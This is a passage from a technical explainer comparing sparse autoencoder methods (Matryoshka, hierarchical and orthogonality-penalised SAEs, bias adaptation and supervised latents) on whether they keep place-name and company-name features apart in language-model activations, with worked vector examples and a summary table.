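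Chanin and colleagues also trained reweighted SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with ten random seeds for each setting. They set the weight of each level to a fixed multiple of the weight of the next level up. With a multiple of 0.75, the weights are:

| Latents in the level | 128 | 512 | 2,048 | 8,192 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 1 |

Using a multiple of about 0.75 gave better results than both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE on feature splitting, probing with a few latents, and targeted probe perturbation. It also kept absorption low.

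Targeted probe perturbation is the most relevant of these tests. It trains a classifier for each of several classes, then checks whether ablating a few latents can damage one classifier without harming the others. A related test, which measures how well ablation removes an unwanted concept, gave better scores at higher multiples. Chanin and colleagues expected the two tests to agree and could not fully explain why they didn't. They don't report results for places and companies, and their probing dataset for parts of speech left out proper nouns.

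A much wider SAE may make this kind of structure unnecessary. Peng and colleagues argue that a parent feature that disappears as an SAE grows should return once the SAE is large enough, provided the sparsity is right. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models, which turn text into vectors. For a hierarchy of geographic features, both broad and narrow levels were easiest to find at one of the two largest widths. In some cases, recovery of the parent fell and then rose again as width increased.

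This conflicts with the view that absorption simply gets worse with width. But the vectors in these experiments came from embedding models, so their structure may differ from that of activations inside a model that predicts the next token. A geographic hierarchy also doesn't test whether companies stay separate from places.

### A latent with its own sublatents

A Matryoshka SAE still has a flat list of latents, and a researcher has to work out which narrow latents belong to which broad one. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, instead give every broad latent a small SAE of its own. The reconstruction is:

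x̂ = Σ [ zⱼdⱼ + Uⱼ SAEⱼ(Vⱼx) ], summed over the active broad latents j

The first part is a broad latent's usual contribution, its activation zⱼ times its decoder direction dⱼ. For the second part, Vⱼ compresses the activation to four or eight numbers. The small SAE then picks one of its 16 or 64 sublatents, and Uⱼ turns the result back into a full-sized vector. A sublatent can fire only if its broad latent does.

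In Muchane and colleagues' architecture, a broad latent could represent "name" with direction e, and its sublatents could add u for places or v for companies. Only one sublatent can fire at a time, which suits types that exclude each other. However, they also add a term, with a weight of 0.1, that makes the broad latents reconstruct the activation by themselves. Like the inner level of a Matryoshka SAE, this term favours the blend 2e + u + v over e.

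The architecture doesn't guarantee a split by entity type, either. In a small test on the vectors that Gemma 2 2B uses for its output words, "Chicago" activated a broad latent that the researchers describe as "US states" and a sublatent for Midwestern states. Chicago is a city, so both labels are probably too narrow. The broad latent seems to divide places by region.

Muchane and colleagues also mention a broad latent for the Bay Area with sublatents for things in the region, such as Stanford. If that broad latent also fires on San Francisco, it covers both a place and an organisation because they are in the same region. The hierarchy would make this overlap easier to understand but would not remove it.

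In their main experiments, Muchane and colleagues trained SAEs on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. The hierarchical SAE reconstructed activations much better than a standard TopK SAE with the same number of top-level latents. The version with 64 sublatents for each broad latent matched a standard SAE that took four times as much compute. It also had less absorption on the first-letter task, and its absorption grew more slowly with width.

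Some of the gain in reconstruction may come from using more directions. Both kinds of SAE had 32 active latents, but each active latent in the hierarchical SAE could also activate a sublatent. Muchane and colleagues claim only a moderate improvement in interpretability, and they still found some latents hard to interpret.

The hierarchical SAE also responded more consistently to translations of the same text. Muchane and colleagues compared the eight strongest latents at the end of an English passage with those for its French translation. On average, 8.4 of the 16 latents appeared in only one of the two lists, compared with 9.8 for the standard SAE. This suggests that the hierarchical SAE had fewer duplicate latents for different languages, but the comparison doesn't test whether one latent covers two categories.

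*Tree SAE* (2026), a later tree-shaped design, has the same limitation. It measures absorption and splitting with first-letter tasks, and uses the average cosine similarity between each latent and its closest neighbour to measure how often latents combine the same features. As with the decoder measure in the previous section, having separate latents for places and companies would worsen an SAE's score on this average, so a single blended latent might score better.

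### Penalties on similar directions

Another approach is to push decoder directions apart. OrtSAE penalises pairs of latents with a high cosine, and compares them within chunks of the dictionary. The chunks reduce the cost, since splitting a dictionary into eight equal parts leaves only about an eighth of the pairs. *Superposition Without Interference* (2026) uses a similar penalty with a TopK SAE:

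loss = ‖x − x̂‖ / ‖x‖ + λ Σ (dᵢ · dⱼ)², summed over pairs of latents

If every decoder direction has length 1, each term of the sum is a squared cosine. The sum is smallest when all the directions are perpendicular, but in a dictionary with more latents than dimensions they can only be close to perpendicular.

Whether this discards what places and companies share depends on the rest of the dictionary. In the example, the directions e + u and e + v are 60° apart. If one latent can fire at a time, making the two perpendicular means turning each by 15° away from the other. With the same directions in the encoder and decoder, the options compare as follows:

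| Latents for names | Cosine between place and company latents | Error on each name | Place latent's response to a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| e + u and e + v, one active | 0.5 | 0 | 0.71 |
| the same two, turned to a right angle | 0 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| e, u and v, two active | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the turn, the place latent points along 0.58e + 0.79u − 0.21v. It has lost some of the name component and gained a negative company component, but it responds only about half as strongly to companies. If the SAE has a third latent and can activate two at once, the shared component can have its own latent and this tradeoff is unnecessary. An orthogonality penalty is therefore more likely to discard shared information when the dictionary is narrow or L0 is low.

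The penalty also can't split a latent that already combines the two categories. If 2e + u + v is the only latent for names, there is no second name latent to separate it from. The penalty helps more when many latents contain part of the same feature, as happens when L0 is too low. But the penalty also reduces the cosines used by the decoder measure in the previous section, so that measure is less useful for choosing the L0 of an SAE trained with the penalty.

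There is also a theoretical reason not to treat every pair of latents alike. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) predicts that ordinary training makes two decoder directions perpendicular mainly when their latents often fire together. A "name" latent would often fire with a "place" latent, but place and company latents would not often fire together, so the SAE gains little from making their directions perpendicular. The paper also describes other ways to reduce interference, such as lowering a latent's bias (the offset that controls when it starts to fire) or using different directions in the encoder and decoder.

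In their hierarchical SAE, Muchane and colleagues penalise overlap between the encoder direction of one broad latent and the decoder direction of another. Suppose the place latent detects u and adds e + u, while the company latent detects v and adds e + v. Since u is perpendicular to e + v, and v to e + u, the penalty is zero even though both latents add the shared component e. In theory, this penalty is better for keeping the categories apart without discarding what they have in common. Muchane and colleagues intended it to make latents easier to combine and are unsure whether it does, but they found that it prevented most latents from going dead.

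Two other methods from 2026 use more selective penalties. *MetaSAEs* trains a second SAE alongside the main one and penalises latents whose decoder directions the second SAE can rebuild from a few parts. If a latent combines five perpendicular features equally, its cosine with each is only about 0.45. A penalty on pairs would be based on five modest overlaps, whereas the second SAE could rebuild the latent completely. The method should therefore detect mixtures better, but it could also break up useful latents, such as a place latent pointing along e + u.

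*C²R* (2026) weights each pair of latents by the squared cosine of their decoder directions, and scales the penalty by how strongly they activate. A pair with a cosine of 0.5 therefore gets a quarter of the weight of a pair with identical directions. The paper argues that this protects rare features, which a uniform penalty might destroy early in training, and reports further improvements from combining the method with OrtSAE. A condition that the argument relies on held for 88% of the latent pairs that showed absorption in Gemma 2 2B, and most of the exceptions showed very little absorption. However, the method is designed to reduce splitting and absorption, not to separate a latent that covers two categories.

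### Controlling how often latents fire

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) controls how often each latent fires, without constraining the decoder directions. Its method, group bias adaptation, divides the latents into groups with different target frequencies. By default, it uses ten groups, with targets from 10% of tokens down to 0.1%. Every 50 training steps, it lowers the bias of latents that fire more often than their target and raises the bias of latents that almost never fire.

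This could help with a lopsided mixture. When 80% of the names are places and 20% are companies, the earlier blend responds at 1.40 to places and 0.85 to companies. Lowering its bias by 0.9 would stop it responding to companies, and further training would then move its direction towards places. But the balanced blend responds at 1.22 to both, so changing the bias alone could not separate them.

Chen and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the method recovers every feature, under several assumptions:

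- Each activation contains only a few features, and each feature appears often enough and strongly enough to learn.
- The features have random directions, which makes them nearly perpendicular.
- Any two features rarely occur together. With n features, the share of one feature's occurrences that also contain the other must be far below 1/√n, which is 1% for 10,000 features.
- The SAE is very wide. The proof requires roughly n^1.5 latents or more, or at least a million for 10,000 features.

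The assumption about co-occurrence matters in practice. In a synthetic test with 256 features, recovery dropped sharply as the share approached 1/√256, or about 6%. The width requirement seems less strict, because Chen and colleagues recovered all the features in other simulations with far fewer latents than the proof requires.

Names violate the assumptions whichever way we describe them. If the features are e, u and v, then e is present in 100% of the cases where u is. If the features are "place" and "company", they rarely occur together, but their directions have a cosine of 0.5, which is far from perpendicular. The proof therefore doesn't show that the method would separate the two categories, and it doesn't cover dictionaries that are too narrow.

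In experiments on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the full method reconstructed activations about as well as TopK and better than L1. Its latents were more consistent across three training runs than TopK's, but less consistent than L1's in three of four comparisons. A latent that blends categories could easily reappear in every run if blending minimises the loss, so consistency isn't evidence that a latent represents only one category. Chen and colleagues did not test how well the method distinguishes entity types.

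*Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, by Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025), limits which latents can fire. For each batch of tokens, their method scores every latent, for example by its overall activation, and allows only the highest-scoring ones to be selected. This keeps strong but rare latents from displacing ones that fire moderately on many tokens. On a layer of Pythia-160M, the best versions had less absorption and better probing results than BatchTopK, but somewhat worse reconstruction. On synthetic data they performed far worse than BatchTopK, and the researchers were still looking for the cause.

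Limiting which latents can fire in a batch could make places and companies harder to separate. If tokens activate 50 latents on average and the method allows three times that many, only 150 latents can fire anywhere in the batch. These would probably include a common latent for names, but might not include one for a particular kind of company. The SAE would then behave more like a narrow dictionary, although Oozeer and colleagues didn't test whether this increases hedging.

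### Categories chosen in advance

The most direct way to separate places from companies is to train on labelled examples of both. The resulting direction depends heavily on what places are compared with. DiffMean, for example, subtracts one average activation from another. Comparing places with text that contains no names gives e + u, which responds half as strongly to companies as to places. If we compare places with companies instead, the shared part e cancels, leaving u − v. That direction gives a positive value for "Lisbon", a negative value for "Siemens", and 0 for "LeBron James" and any word that isn't a name.

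Supervised methods often detect concepts better than SAEs do. Chanin and colleagues cite two comparisons with this result and suspect that hedging is one of the main reasons SAEs do worse. In one of the comparisons, simple probes did better even with very few training examples.

An SAE could also use labels directly. One could reserve a latent for places and another for companies, and add this term to the loss:

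μ [ (a₁ − y₁)² + (a₂ − y₂)² ]

Here a₁ and a₂ are the activations of the two latents, y₁ and y₂ are 1 if the token belongs to the matching category and 0 otherwise, and μ sets how much the labels matter. The other latents would train as usual. No one seems to have published such an SAE for places and companies.

Labels would determine when these two latents fire, but not everything they add to the reconstruction. If the companies in the training text were mostly American, the company latent's decoder direction could also include "United States". Other latents could still fire on both categories. The SAE would also inherit the annotators' rules for cases such as "Germany withdrew from the talks".

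A supervised latent shows that place names and company names are separable in the activations, which is useful to know before attributing their shared features to the SAE. But it doesn't show how the language model itself groups names, because a classifier could separate them using a distinction the model never relies on.

### The methods compared

Many of the entries below are inferences from the invented examples, since the published tests mostly measure absorption, reconstruction or first letters.

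| Method | What it helps separate | What it may worsen | Known test on entity types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAE | broad latents from the narrow ones that absorb them | hedging in the inner levels | none |
| Reweighted Matryoshka SAE | the same, with less hedging | no single weight suits both common and rare categories | none |
| Hierarchical SAE | variants of one broad concept | may group names by region instead of type | individual examples only |
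| Orthogonality penalty | latents with similar decoder directions | can remove part of what two categories share | none known |
| Decomposability penalty (MetaSAEs) | latents that combine several others | may break up useful latents such as "place" | none known |
| Activation-scaled penalty (C²R) | overlapping latents, with less harm to rare ones | effect on mixed latents unknown | none known |
| Group bias adaptation | lopsided mixtures, by silencing weak responses | little help with balanced mixtures | none |
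| Restricted competition between latents | common latents from rare, strong ones | reconstruction, and possibly hedging | none |
| Supervised directions or latents | the labelled categories | depends on the annotators' rules and misses unlabelled concepts | yes, with probes for people, places and organisations |
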